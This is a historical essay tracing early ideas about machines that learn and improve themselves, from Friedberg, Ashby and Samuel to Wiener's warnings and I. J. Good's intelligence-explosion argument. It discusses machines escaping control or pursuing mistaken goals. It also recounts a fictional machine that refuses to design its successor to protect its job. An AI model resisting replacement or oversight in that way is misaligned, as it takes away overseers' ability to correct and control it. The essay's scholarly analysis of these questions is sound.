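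Friedberg used the 704 to simulate a much simpler computer, which he called Herman, together with a "Teacher" that checked Herman's answers and a "Learner" that changed Herman's program but not the 704's own. Herman's program always had 64 instructions of 14 binary digits each. Friedberg designed Herman so that every 14-digit binary number was a valid instruction and any 64 of them made a program that would run, which let the Learner make random changes without breaking the program. Each location could hold any of 16,384 instructions, so there were more than 10²⁶⁹ possible programs.

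The tasks were tiny. One was to compute the "and" of two binary digits (1 if both digits are 1, otherwise 0) and store the result at a particular place in memory. For each task, the Learner started with a random program, ran it, and recorded only whether the program had succeeded.

*A Learning Machine* (Friedberg, 1958) proposed a way to improve programs gradually, using a rule that assigned credit one location at a time. For each location, the Learner favoured the instruction that had most often been present when the program succeeded. If a program with a certain instruction in location 12 gave the right answer, that instruction became more likely to appear there in later trials. The instructions in the other 63 locations also became more likely to reappear in their own locations, whether or not they had contributed anything.

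Herman learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but on one of the simplest, it failed several hundred thousand times before its first success. The method took about 1,000 times longer than replacing the whole program with 64 random instructions after every failure would have taken. Friedberg told The Harvard Crimson that he wasn't satisfied with how the machine had succeeded, and that he was as close to his ultimate goals as the first person to notice paper sticking to a comb was to discovering radio.

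### Why learning did worse than chance

Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, gave two reasons why a method that uses its experience can do worse than one that ignores it. Both apply well beyond Herman.

The first is about the size of the steps. Suppose a machine has ten dials and a meter that shows how well it is working. In hill-climbing, an engineer turns each dial slightly, sees whether the reading rises, and keeps turning in the direction that helps. The main attraction of this method is that the number of tests grows only in proportion to the number of dials, so a machine with twenty dials needs only about twice as many. But hill-climbing works only if a small turn of a dial produces a small change on the meter.

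Replacing a single instruction in a program usually either leaves the answer unchanged or ruins the program. Minsky called this the "mesa phenomenon", after the flat-topped hills of the American Southwest, because a map of performance would consist mostly of level ground and cliffs. A learner that takes small steps on level ground can't tell which direction leads to improvement.

This also explains how the learner can do worse than chance. If 99 out of 100 single changes to a failing program don't change its behaviour, the learner needs about 100 trials to test one new behaviour, while a machine that replaces the whole program at random probably tests a new one on almost every trial.

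The second reason is what Minsky called the credit-assignment problem. A game of chess or a run of a program ends in success or failure, but the result alone doesn't show which of the vast number of decisions behind it deserve the credit. One could divide the credit equally among them, but Minsky thought this would work only where the decisions were more or less independent of each other, and that machines with such independent decisions were correspondingly weak at solving problems.

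Instructions in a program depend on one another. To compute "and", Herman might need one instruction to work out the result and another to store it in the right place. While the storing instruction is missing, programs with the calculating instruction fail about as often as programs with a random one in its place, so its record gives the Learner no basis for keeping it. Friedberg's rule could not give credit to the pair. Nor, in larger programs, could it credit groups of instructions that work together as subroutines, or groups of subroutines that work together.

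The "and" task poses a further problem because the right answer is 0 three times out of four when the two digits are chosen at random. A program that ignores the digits and always leaves a 0 will therefore succeed in 75 per cent of its trials, and its instructions will build up a good record. To reach a correct program, the Learner would then have to give up instructions that usually work.

In 1955, Newell had planned to handle this difficulty by having his chess machine give credit for subgoals. Minsky agreed with him entirely, and complained that many people working on "self-organizing" systems did not seem to find the problem urgent.

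### The 1959 sequel

Friedberg then worked with two colleagues, Bradford Dunham and James North, to improve the machine. In a second part of *A Learning Machine* (1959), they changed how the Learner generated programs and how it gave credit. They also tried "priming" it with some useful instructions at the start. With these changes, the machine improved but still did slightly worse than chance.

They had also run machines without the scoring mechanism, and those generally did worse than the machines that kept scores, so they concluded that grading individual instructions could provide a basis for a learning machine. Minsky disagreed. He thought each improvement had simply made the search take larger steps, which made it more random and brought it closer to chance. He wanted to see at least some results better than chance before he would accept that the learning mechanism was working.

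The two sides used different baselines. The comparison with unscored machines is good evidence that the scores contained some information, and Minsky's point about step size doesn't fully refute it. But a mechanism that improves a bad method is no use if abandoning the method works even better. Random search was the right baseline for judging whether a machine could program itself, because it was the alternative that required the least effort.

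The most successful part of the sequel used no scores. Friedberg and colleagues treated automatic debugging as search, and found that it helped to split a problem into parts and deal with them in order of difficulty. For example, if one random program in 300,000 can do a certain task, a machine that gets credit only for doing two such tasks at once has to try about 90 billion programs (300,000 × 300,000). If it can solve the first, keep the solution, and then solve the second, it needs to try only about 600,000. This reduction depends on knowing where to divide the problem and being able to test each part separately, which random search doesn't provide.

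### Building on earlier programs

Minsky was convinced that no learning scheme could be of very general use unless it could build on its own earlier results. A machine would need a graded series of problems, which he called a training sequence. It should be able to solve the first problem with the methods it already had, and each later one with fairly simple combinations of the methods it had developed so far. The only alternatives he could see were to give the machine advanced abilities from the beginning or to search on the scale of biological evolution.

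The next year, Aiko Hormann made a proposal of this kind at the System Development Corporation, a Santa Monica company that had grown out of RAND. *Programs for Machine Learning* (1962) described a system that would build some of its own programs from basic instructions and programs it already had. The paper's examples included the Tower of Hanoi with three and four discs.

That puzzle illustrates what reuse can do. The shortest solution takes 7 moves with three discs, 15 with four and 31 with five, so a program that searches for each solution from the beginning must find one roughly twice as long each time a disc is added. But a machine that has a routine for three discs can write the one for four in three steps: run the old routine, move the largest disc, and run the old routine again. It can build the routine for five discs from the routine for four in the same way, and so on. Because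 each routine can reuse the one before it, the next is no harder to write, which is roughly what the returns premise requires.

Few problems are as regular as this, and early routines can also hinder later learning. Minsky noted that a machine tends to build on its first generalisations. If it later finds better ones, it has to translate or abandon everything it stored using the old ones, which may take a great deal of work. He concluded that people would have to choose a machine's early problems very shrewdly. A person would therefore be responsible for much of what the machine later achieved.

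### Simon's Heuristic Compiler

Herbert Simon wanted a program that could use information about what its instructions did to work out which ones it needed. Friedberg's machine had no such information. Simon's 1963 RAND report, *The Heuristic Compiler*, investigated the kinds of problem-solving that go into programming, and the kinds of language and representation that more sophisticated compilers would need. It treated writing a routine as a problem for means-ends analysis, the method used by GPS.

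One way to specify a routine was to describe the relevant parts of the computer's memory before and after it ran, without listing the steps in between. In GPS's terms, the objects were states of the memory, the differences were places in memory that did not yet have the right contents, and the operators were instructions in IPL-V, the programming language that Newell, Shaw and Simon had developed.

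In a simplified example of the reasoning, the routine has to copy the symbol in box A into box B. The computer can copy the contents of a box into a working register, or the contents of the register into a box, but it can't copy directly from one box to another.

1. The compiler compares the two descriptions and finds that B has the wrong symbol in it.
2. The instruction "copy the register into B" changes B, but it helps only if the register already contains the symbol from A. It doesn't, so the compiler sets up a subgoal to put it there.
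3. The instruction "copy A into the register" achieves the subgoal.

The finished routine runs in the reverse order of the reasoning. It first copies A into the register, then copies the register into B. The compiler chose each instruction for a known purpose, so it needed no trial runs and the credit-assignment problem did not arise.

But the compiler has trouble with a slightly harder task, swapping the contents of A and B. It finds that A should contain B's symbol and copies it there, which erases the old symbol in A that it needs to put in B. The routine should first have saved that symbol in a spare box. Saving it doesn't bring A or B any closer to its final state, so a compiler working only from a list of differences would leave that step out. GPS had the same weakness with the missionaries and cannibals puzzle.

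Describing fixed boxes before and after a routine runs also works only for some routines. Most useful programs repeat their steps, for example to sort a list of any length. One sorted list of five names doesn't determine what the program should do with fifty, so the user would have to describe the general rule, which can be nearly as much work as writing the program.

Simon was interested in what the Heuristic Compiler revealed about the task of programming, and did not claim that it was a practical way to produce programs. Fraser later complained in *A knowledge based code generator generator* that general methods such as means-ends analysis force a program into slow, exponential searches. Fraser's program, XGEN, instead used rules that codified what human programmers already knew. It took a description of a computer and produced the part of a compiler that generates instructions for it.

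Neither Friedberg's machine nor Simon's compiler could have improved itself. In Friedberg's machine, the Learner could change only 64 instructions, and its own were not among them. Simon's Heuristic Compiler could in principle have worked on its own routines, but a user would have had to describe what the better routine should do as a state of memory, and nobody could have described "be a better compiler" that way.

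### From writing code to doing without a programmer

A 1962 remark attributed to Newell sets a higher standard, that a fully capable program could be recognised by its ability to do without a programmer. By this test, how much code a machine writes doesn't matter if a person still has to decide what the code is for.

The distinction now matters in practice. Chan and colleagues reported that AI was writing over 80 per cent of the approved code at Anthropic by May 2026. It completed a much smaller share of research and development work with only high-level supervision. That work comes closer to meeting Newell's test, although it was still supervised.

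Code-writing on this scale meets the weak form of the threshold premise many times over, and it provides feedback whenever the code is used to build the next system. It doesn't by itself satisfy the returns premise. Suppose that coding takes up 40 per cent of the time needed to develop a new AI system, and that running experiments, interpreting them and deciding what to try next take up the rest. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, development takes 64 per cent as long, so it goes about 1.56 times as fast. If AI makes the coding ten times faster again, the speed rises only to about 1.66 times the original, a gain about a sixth as large as the first. Even instant coding couldn't raise it above 1.67 times. To go further, AI would have to take over some of the other 60 per cent.

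## Whether a machine can outdo its designer: Ashby, Samuel and Wiener

A machine that did without a programmer would have to find things its programmer didn't know. Many people in the 1950s thought this was impossible, because they believed a machine could only do what its maker built it to do. If they were right, the threshold premise fails, and there is no need to argue about feedback or returns.

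Chess was the usual test case for whether a machine could outdo its designer. In *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (Scientific American, 1950), Shannon remarked that a machine "might well defeat the program designer", and that a designer who was annoyed enough could easily weaken its play. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby took the question more seriously in a 1952 paper, "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?"

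Ashby asked whether a machine can show more design than its designer put into it. A famous argument for the existence of God assumes that nothing can. The introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of Ashby's collected papers, summarises the reply. A machine that can use information from its own experience can eventually show more design than it started with. Its true designer is then both the person who built it and the environment that supplied the information.

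Suppose a chess position allows 30 moves and the designer has no idea which is best. The machine tries each move in 1,000 games, with both sides choosing the later moves at random, and counts the wins. One move wins 500 games and the others about 400 each. Luck typically shifts such a count by about 15 games, so the better move will almost certainly stand out. The designer supplied the rules, a source of random moves and a way to recognise a win, but the machine found the best move.

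The machine still has to get its selection from somewhere, in this case partly from the designer's definition of a win and partly from the results of 30,000 games, which is a lot of play to choose one move in one position. The choice is only as good as those results. A move that does well in random games may fail against a master, and if the designer had accidentally recorded losses as wins, the same procedure would have picked the worst move just as reliably.

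### Ashby's intelligence-amplifier

Ashby turned this reasoning into a general plan in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956). He compared thinking with physical work. A workman's muscles supply about a tenth of a horsepower, but engines let him control a thousand. An amplifier with the same ratio, Ashby wrote, would give a person an IQ of a million. (The figure means little, because IQ shows where someone stands among other people and doesn't measure an amount of intelligence.)

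Ashby argued that solving a problem means selecting the right answer from the possible ones, which are easy to produce. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 has 13 symbols, and if each could be any of 50 signs, 73 binary digits are enough to specify it. He calculated that if each molecule's turns to left and right count as binary digits, the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out the equation more than 100,000 times a second. They also spell out every false equation of the same length. A child who learns mathematics stops writing the false ones and so becomes, in Ashby's words, "not more but less productive".

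The obvious objection was that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select. Ashby replied that selection can happen in two stages, with more of it in the second. Suppose he knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decides to telephone Green. Choosing between two options is a selection of one bit, and each further bit doubles the number of options. His one-bit decision then leads to a selection of 15.6 bits when his secretary finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory.

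But the secretary could do this only because somebody had compiled a directory that matched names to numbers. In Ashby's own comparison, a stoker can drive a whole factory only because the coal already contains the energy. In the same way, a machine that selects more than its designer did needs information from a source other than the designer.

In Ashby's design, the information came from the thing the machine was meant to control. The designer specified the conditions to be reached, and the machine made random changes until they held and remained stable. Ashby's Homeostat worked this way. It had four connected boxes, each with a needle, and each box affected the others. If a bystander altered the connections, the machine tried new settings until all four needles came to rest in the centre. Ashby had supplied about 300,000 combinations from a table of random numbers, without working out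 which would be stable.

He hoped that a much larger machine could do the same for a country. The designer might ask for fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a family income of at least £500 a year, and leave the machine to find a form of organisation that met those conditions.

### How long would the search take?

Ashby recognised that a random search might take far too long. He gave the example of a chess position with ten men on each side, each able to move to about six squares. He estimated that a machine checking a million possibilities a second would need nearly a billion billion years to look two moves ahead for both players. The estimate is wrong because he multiplied the possibilities as if all ten men moved on every turn. A player moves only one, so there are about 60 choices a turn and about 13 million sequences of four turns (60 × 60 × 60 × 60),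 which the machine could check in about 13 seconds.

Longer searches do become impossible, however, and Ashby's best answer was to divide them up. If a solution has 1,000 parts with 100 possibilities for each, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, which no machine could check. If the machine can choose each part separately, it needs only 100,000 tests, which take a little over a day at one test a second. Ashby thought social and economic problems would often divide this way, though he admitted that nobody had studied the question properly.

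Ashby was also encouraged that small changes in the natural world usually have small effects, which lets a search move steadily towards a better answer. In chess, moving a rook by one square can transform a position, so he considered the game a misleading test for a mechanical brain. But Friedberg's experiments soon showed that small changes to a computer program can have large effects too. Ashby's method is therefore least promising for writing better programs, one of the main things a machine would have to do to improve its successors.

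Ashby distinguished "our problem", which was to design the solving-machine, from the machine's problem, which was the one people wanted it to solve. An intelligence explosion would require people to give the machine the problem of designing machines, and Ashby's plan didn't include this. He argued that a machine could be better than its designer at the problem it was built for, but not that it could be better at designing machines.

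### How Samuel's program chose its moves

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote the first well-known program to outplay its author. His checkers program looked ahead at possible moves and replies and scored the resulting positions. Suppose it is considering two moves, A and B. After A, the opponent has two replies, which lead to positions worth 2 and 1 to the program. The opponent will choose the reply that is worse for the program, so A is worth 1. After B, the replies lead to positions worth −3 and 6, so B is worth −3. The program therefore plays A, even though B could have led to the best of the four positions.

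Once the program has found that A is worth 1, it can reject B as soon as it reaches the reply worth −3, without examining the other reply. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes which move the program chooses. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, a 1967 sequel to his first paper, Samuel estimated the time saved, assuming eight possible moves a turn. If the program examined the moves in an ideal order, it could look about ten moves ahead, counting both players' moves, in about five minutes. Without pruning, the same search would take more than 1,000 hours.

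To score a position, the program measured features such as mobility, the number of squares to which a player's pieces could move. It multiplied each feature by a weight that reflected its importance and added the results. Shannon's scoring formula for chess worked the same way.

### How it learned

Samuel tried two methods. In one, rote learning, the program stored positions from its games together with the scores it had found by looking ahead. If it had scored a position by looking three moves ahead, and later reached that position at the end of another three-move search, the stored score gave it the equivalent of a six-move search. The program improved slowly but steadily, and the method worked best in the opening and the endgame.

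In the other method, which Samuel called generalization learning, the program adjusted the weights in its formula. It scored the current position with the formula, then scored it again by looking ahead. The second score was usually more reliable, because looking ahead accounts for captures and other consequences that the formula can miss. The program treated the difference between the two scores as an error in the formula.

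Suppose the formula uses only mobility, with a weight of 2, and control of the centre, with a weight of 1. In the current position, the program is ahead by 3 on mobility and behind by 2 on control of the centre, so the formula gives (2 × 3) − (1 × 2) = 4. Looking ahead gives a score of 9, so the formula was 5 too low. It seems to have given too little weight to mobility and too much to control of the centre.

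A simple correction is to change each weight by 0.02 times the error times the value of the feature:

- The weight for mobility rises by 0.02 × 5 × 3 = 0.3, to 2.3.
- The weight for control of the centre changes by 0.02 × 5 × (−2) = −0.2, and so falls to 0.8.

The formula now gives the same position a score of (2.3 × 3) − (0.8 × 2) = 5.3, which is closer to 9. The correction is small because other positions may need the opposite change. Samuel's program adjusted its weights less directly. Over many moves, it recorded how often each feature had the same sign as the error, and set the weights from these correlations.

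This method gave the program something to learn from on every move, which eased the credit-assignment problem. But the program was correcting its scores with other scores from the same formula. A formula that scored every position zero would never be corrected, since looking ahead would only find more zeros. Samuel prevented this by fixing the weight for being ahead in pieces, so that capturing pieces and keeping its own always counted toward the program's score.

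### Better than Samuel, but not the champions

Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a computer could learn, in only 8 or 10 hours of machine play, to play better checkers than the person who had written its program. He had given it the rules, a "sense of direction" and a list of features that might matter, but had not told it their correct weights or even whether each was good or bad. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, put the time for such machines at 10 to 20 hours.

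Samuel's checkers program answered the objection that a machine can never be better at a task than its designer. Outplaying Samuel did not take much skill, though, as he described himself as "not a very good checker player". In 1962 the program beat Robert Nealey, described as a checkers master in a reader's note on Wiener's article, but a single game is weak evidence of strength. Stronger players beat it. In 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four of his games against it by mail and drew one hurried game at the board. K. D. Hanson, the Pacific Coast champion, later beat newer versions twice.

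The program also stopped improving. Samuel wrote that generalization learning was faster than rote learning but soon approached a plateau, because the list of features was inadequate. Further rounds of adjustment brought smaller and smaller gains, so the gain ratio was below 1. Once the program had found good weights for its features, it could improve only with different features or a different way of combining them.

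People had to supply both. The program could replace a feature that seemed useless with another from a reserve list, but Samuel had written that list too. In 1967 the program was using 27 features. Samuel had consulted some of the best checkers players in the world, but found they could hardly put what they knew into words. He had improved the search and found a better way to combine features, but had made no progress in getting the program to invent new ones.

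Samuel's program had overtaken him at checkers, but he was still better at designing checkers programs. He thought that deciding which heuristics to use was "an even more complicated task" than playing checkers, and that it also needed heuristics. He couldn't test each change separately because the heuristics affected each other, so he changed several at once and used incomplete tests to judge whether he was going in the right direction. He noted that he was learning how to improve the program's search and that it would be nice to give this task to the computer, but nobody had found a practical way to do so.

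Later versions of Samuel's program also learned from published games between masters. Samuel (1977), in *The Duke vs Stanford Computer-to-Computer Checker Match*, described two games between a 1970 version of his program and a newer program by Eric Jensen and Tom Truscott of Duke University. Jensen and Truscott had given their program as much human knowledge of checkers as they could, while Samuel's had worked out its weights from the masters' games. The Duke program seemed to be winning both games when time ran out, though later analysis suggested one might have been a draw. In one game, Samuel's program had apparently repeated a mistake someone made when entering the masters' moves.

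Samuel still believed that a program would need some form of learning to beat every human player. A 2007 solution of checkers, which took 18 years of computing, showed that either side can guarantee a draw with perfect play. A machine that follows the solution can't lose, whether or not it can learn. AlphaZero later played chess without a list of features written by humans.

### Wiener's warning

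Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, saw Samuel's results as a warning. He gave a lecture on the subject in Chicago in December 1959, and the journal Science published a version the following May. He argued that machines could already go beyond "some of the limitations of their designers", which made them effective but also potentially dangerous. He attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. People who held this belief assumed they could always interfere with a machine, and dismissed Butler's fear that machines would take control.

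Wiener's evidence was that a checkers machine could beat its programmer with tactics, and even weights, that the programmer had not foreseen. He concluded that such machines escape from the "completely effective control" of the people who made them. That doesn't follow, because Samuel could stop the game whenever he liked, even though he couldn't predict his program's moves.

Wiener's argument about speed is stronger, and doesn't depend on machines being more intelligent than people. A machine may act so quickly that people understand what it is doing only after it has finished, when it is too late for the correction they could in theory make. He imagined an automatic bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner might go bankrupt, with an enormous stock of unsaleable bottles, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

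An off switch isn't enough in such a case, because someone has to know when to use it. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a disorder in which a patient's muscles may work but the patient can't stand up because they can't sense the position of their limbs.

He also worried about machines with the wrong goal. Nobody could train a machine for nuclear war on real examples, so its makers would have to use war games. If the rules for winning didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while destroying the country. He wrote that people who use a machine they can't interrupt must be sure that its purpose is the one they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". Ashby's plan for the economy has the same weakness, because a machine told to keep violent crime below ten cases a week might find an arrangement in which people stopped reporting it.

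None of this requires an intelligence explosion, but Wiener did discuss machines that improve at several levels. A simple game-playing machine uses fixed weights, while a learning machine revises them. A more advanced learning machine might also judge which past games are still worth learning from. Wiener saw no particular limit to how many levels people could build into machines. He thought the brain would remain better at some level for a long time, though that level might keep rising. He saw the brain's great advantage as its ability to "modify itself into a new machine". He did not suggest that machines would add the levels themselves, or that each level would make the next easier to build. He thought trying to find the best policy at every level at once would lead only to confusion.

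### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied in Science in September 1960, and Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reprints the central passage. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, doesn't work by magic and has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer has specified. In his view, anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

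Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* presents Samuel as a voice of the computer industry and reproduces a 1960 newspaper headline in which IBM's experts offer similar reassurance. Samuel worked for IBM, but he also knew better than anyone how the checkers program worked. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, treats Wiener's essay as a symbol of a new way of thinking about people and machines, at a time when many people were anxious about automation and nuclear weapons.

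Much of the disagreement between Samuel and Wiener was about words. Both accepted that Samuel's program followed its instructions and could beat the person who wrote them. Samuel counted everything that followed from his instructions as "put in", while Wiener meant only what the programmer had understood or foreseen. Samuel said he didn't know the correct weights when he started the program, so in Wiener's sense the program produced weights that nobody had put in. Ashby's account fits both descriptions, since the designer gives the machine a way to learn and the machine gets the rest from experience.

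Samuel's claim, a version of Lovelace's objection, became a familiar one. In the Fortune article *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, Burck (1964) described a computer's conclusions as "the logical consequences of the data and program fed into it". This is true, but people often don't know the consequences of what they already accept. Every theorem the Logic Theorist proved followed logically from the axioms, yet someone could understand all the axioms without knowing the theorems. So the fact that computers do only what they are told is no reason to think they can't discover something new, or design a machine better than any that people have designed.

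The question of will is harder to settle. If people's actions also follow from their biology and experience, then people too produce only what was put into them, and the claim no longer separates them from machines. Samuel rejected this view of people, but a game of checkers could not show whether he was right. The threshold premise doesn't depend on the answer, because it concerns what a machine can do, not whether its intentions are its own.

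Samuel and Wiener also had a factual disagreement about whether people could notice and correct a machine's mistakes in time. Most of Wiener's examples involve machines that carry out their instructions too literally, and a machine doesn't need a will to do that, or to fill a warehouse with bottles. Samuel's own description allows for this danger, because intentions that follow from the programmer's by fixed rules may include some that the programmer would never have approved.

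Others thought it was enough to hold people responsible. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a magazine feature that included an interview with Wiener, the computer scientist Robert Fano compared a computer to a knife, which is dangerous only in the wrong hands. But unlike a knife, the bottle factory keeps running after its owner lets go, until someone realises that it should stop.

Two decades later, Samuel had not changed his mind about Wiener. In drafts of a commentary on a 1952 article by Wiener, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later concern with automation an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears "largely unjustified". He thought that Wiener's followers were blaming computers for human failings. But Samuel acknowledged that computers already handled information far better than Wiener had expected in 1952. He was confident that they would move into many other areas Wiener had considered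 closed to them, and thought that Wiener would have been far more worried if he had foreseen this.

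## I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine, 1959–1970

Wiener imagined machines that learn at several levels, but he assumed that people would build the levels. I. J. Good had suggested giving that work to the machines six months before Wiener's Chicago lecture, in a June 1959 report for IBM called "Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata". In a passage quoted by lukeprog, Good argued that once people have a good enough machine, they can have it design a better one, and an "explosion" will clearly follow. People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. Good thought this might lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, so the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

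Good's 1951 review went only as far as a machine that could do its own programming. The 1959 passage adds feedback, because the machine's work goes into the next machine. But Good didn't specify how capable a machine must be to start this process, or explain why the better machine should be able to produce a still better one.

The perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s, was a network of artificial neurons that learned to recognise simple visual patterns by changing the strength of the connections between them. According to Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, IBM asked Good to evaluate it. Good thought such networks were as likely as programming to lead to an intelligent machine, because so many of their parts work at the same time. He later said that looking into neural networks moved him to write his best-known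 paper on intelligent machines. The explosion argument therefore grew out of a different kind of AI from the Logic Theorist and GPS, whose programmers wrote the rules themselves.

### From a lizard to Newton

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), a short essay in an anthology he edited, Good next tried to describe how people might reach the threshold. He began by noting that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. He concluded that the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which can't play draughts at all. A machine with the intelligence of a baby would cost many times as much, because a lizard has a small brain, but a baby Newton would cost just a small percentage more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built,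 and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

At this stage, Good wrote, there would "unquestionably" be an explosive development in science. He defined "explosive" in a note as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", and he expected medicine to make giant strides every month. This is a weaker claim than predicting an intelligence explosion, because many machines as clever as Newton might speed up science enormously without ever producing anything cleverer than themselves.

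The evolutionary argument is a rough guide at best. Evolution was not directed toward intelligence, and most of those billions of years passed while other things evolved, such as cells and skeletons. The short time between apes and people suggests that human intelligence didn't require a long series of further adaptations, but it doesn't show how hard the next step would be for an engineer or a machine.

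Good also considered that machines might reach a limit, translating languages and writing poetry at great speed but without the inspiration of gifted people. He thought it "odds on" that there was no such limit. If there was, the best hope of an intelligence explosion would be specially bred men and women, who might then find a way past it. In another note he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons becomes impossible to organise, as a business or a country can when it grows too large. He preferred other explanations for why people aren't cleverer, such as that a much bigger head would make the body top-heavy, a constraint that need not apply to a machine.

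One of the anthology's editors objected in brackets that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make much progress. The editor's example was psychical research. The objection is fair, because if the next improvement in machine design were this hard, the explosion would have to wait for it. Good guessed that the explosion would happen in 1978.

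### The 1965 argument, step by step

The version that later writers quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a monograph that grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument itself takes only a few lines:

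1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

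Barrat calls this a "simple and elegant proof". It does prove that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than any person at designing machines, but that follows from the definition. A machine that surpassed people at everything except machine design wouldn't count as ultraintelligent. The difficult question is whether anyone can build a machine that fits the definition.

If the ultraintelligent machine is the best that people can design, a better designer ought to be able to produce what Good called "even better machines", as long as a better design exists. But Good compared the machine with any one man, and it would take a team to design it. Suppose that 1,000 engineers worked on it for ten years, or 10,000 person-years. A machine that could do the work of 50 of the best engineers would be far beyond any one person, yet it would need 200 years to repeat the job. Twenty copies would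 match the original team, but Good expected the first machine to be extremely expensive, so there might not be twenty.

The step from better machines to an explosion is much weaker. Suppose the best human designer scores 10 for design ability, the first ultraintelligent machine scores 100, and its successors score 150, 175, 187.5 and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said it could, but with a gain ratio of 0.5 none of them ever reaches 200. Good needed the returns premise to exclude this case, but he wrote "unquestionably" instead of arguing for it.

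In this example machines still leave human intelligence far behind, but the definition had already put the first machine far ahead. The "last invention" claim also follows from the definition, because inventing is an intellectual activity and an ultraintelligent machine could take it over even if it never designed a successor. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* includes a later passage in which Good says that the machine would be the last invention *because* it would lead to an intelligence explosion. He didn't need the explosion for that claim, but he did need it to show that machines would keep getting more intelligent. In 1965 he gave no indication of how long each round would take.

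### Double the cost

Good comes closest to an argument about returns in the monograph when he replies to the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that if people could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the price.

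This is a good answer to Bowden, who had assumed that machines would stop at the human level, but it is weak support for an explosion. Good gave no evidence for the figure, and even if it is right, it covers only one doubling of cost, from ordinary ability to something beyond genius. The next doubling might add much less. A machine that costs twice as much may be larger without being better organised. Good mentioned that a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a person's, and joked that some whales might be ultraintelligent. If they aren't, intelligence depends heavily on something other than the number of neurons.

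Elsewhere in the monograph, Good guessed that most of the struggle would be in building a machine as intelligent as an ape. He found a baby's progress from comparative ignorance to familiarity with objects and the sounds of speech more remarkable than anything in its later intellectual development. Like the lizard example, this suggests that the last step to human ability is short, but it is no better evidence about progress beyond that level.

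Good addressed one threat to the feedback premise. In a science-fiction story he had come across, a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good replied that the machine could gradually improve itself out of all recognition by acquiring new equipment. In 1962 he had similarly proposed letting a selfish machine grow larger. A machine that improves itself doesn't have to build its own replacement, but extra equipment makes the next improvement easier only if the machine uses it to become a better designer.

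### What would the machine be worth?

The monograph opens with a sentence that most accounts leave out: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good didn't list the dangers he had in mind. He wrote a little later that the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely and might solve problems created by "microbes and men". Barrat connects the sentence with the nuclear arms race and Good's war work, in which computing machines had helped to defeat Germany.

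Somebody had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good called this amount a "keynes" and valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million of them. Simulating all the neurons of a brain, at ten dollars each, might cost $100 billion, but he doubted that anyone would provide more than about a thousandth of a keynes, or £100 million. At the exchange rate of the time, that would have paid for 28 million neurons, less than 1 per cent of the total.

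A thousandth of a keynes is a billionth of a million keynes, so on these figures the investment would be worth making even with a one-in-a-billion chance of success. A payoff as large as a million keynes would justify almost any project, which is a reason to be suspicious of the figure. Good added that "the sign is uncertain", since the machine might make the human race redundant. If success is equally likely to be worth plus or minus a million keynes, its expected value is zero, and nobody should spend anything on it. If the chance of a good outcome is 60 per cent, the expected value is 200,000 keynes. At 40 per cent it is minus 200,000, and a higher chance of building the machine makes the investment worse. The case for building the machine early therefore depends on how likely it is to turn out well, and Good gave no figure for that.

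In the passage that organism.earth reproduces, Good called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. This was more cautious than his guess of 1978, but the century ended without one.

Good expected people and computers to work closely together in the meantime. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman had suggested to him in 1946 that a mathematician might use a computer as "rough paper". The machine would contribute speed and accuracy, and the person would contribute imagination, though Good noted that much of what looks like imagination in an amateur chess player is routine for a master. He thought the achievements of such partnerships by about 1980 would encourage large grants for further work. This is another feedback process, but it depends on funders' decisions.

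### Recall, meaning and the subassembly theory

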